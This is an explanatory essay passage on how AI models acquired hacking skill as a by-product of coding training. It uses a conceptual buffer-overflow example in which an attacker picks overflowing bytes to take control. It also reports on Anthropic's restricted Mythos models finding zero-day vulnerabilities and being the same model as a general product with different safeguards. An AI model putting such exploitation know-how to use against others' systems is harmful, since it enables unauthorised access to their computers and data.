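Hacking is the hardest capability to explain by what customers want. It is as plainly exploitative as anything in the markets, since it means gaining control of someone else's computer, or access to their data, without permission. Yet AI models seem to have acquired much of the skill from training that developers did to serve ordinary programmers.

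Fixing a security bug and exploiting it share most of their steps. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but copies in whatever the user sends. A 100-byte name overwrites the 36 bytes next to that space. A programmer fixing the bug has to read the code, notice the missing length check, send a long name to confirm the problem, and add a limit. An attacker does the same but, instead of adding a limit, chooses the extra 36 bytes to make the computer do what the attacker wants. Both can tell at once whether they succeeded, so hacking is nearly as easy to check as coding.

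Anthropic's products show how closely cybersecurity and general skills are linked. Its Mythos models, which it restricts to trusted users, include tools for cybersecurity work. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to Sacra, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for demanding general work, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. This does not show whether the model's training included security exercises.

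AI models could hack before security customers started paying for them. The Next Web attributes Anthropic's growth first to demand for coding and only more recently to Mythos. Now that security customers are paying, developers have a reason to train models specifically for hacking, so demand may drive the next gains more than it drove the first.
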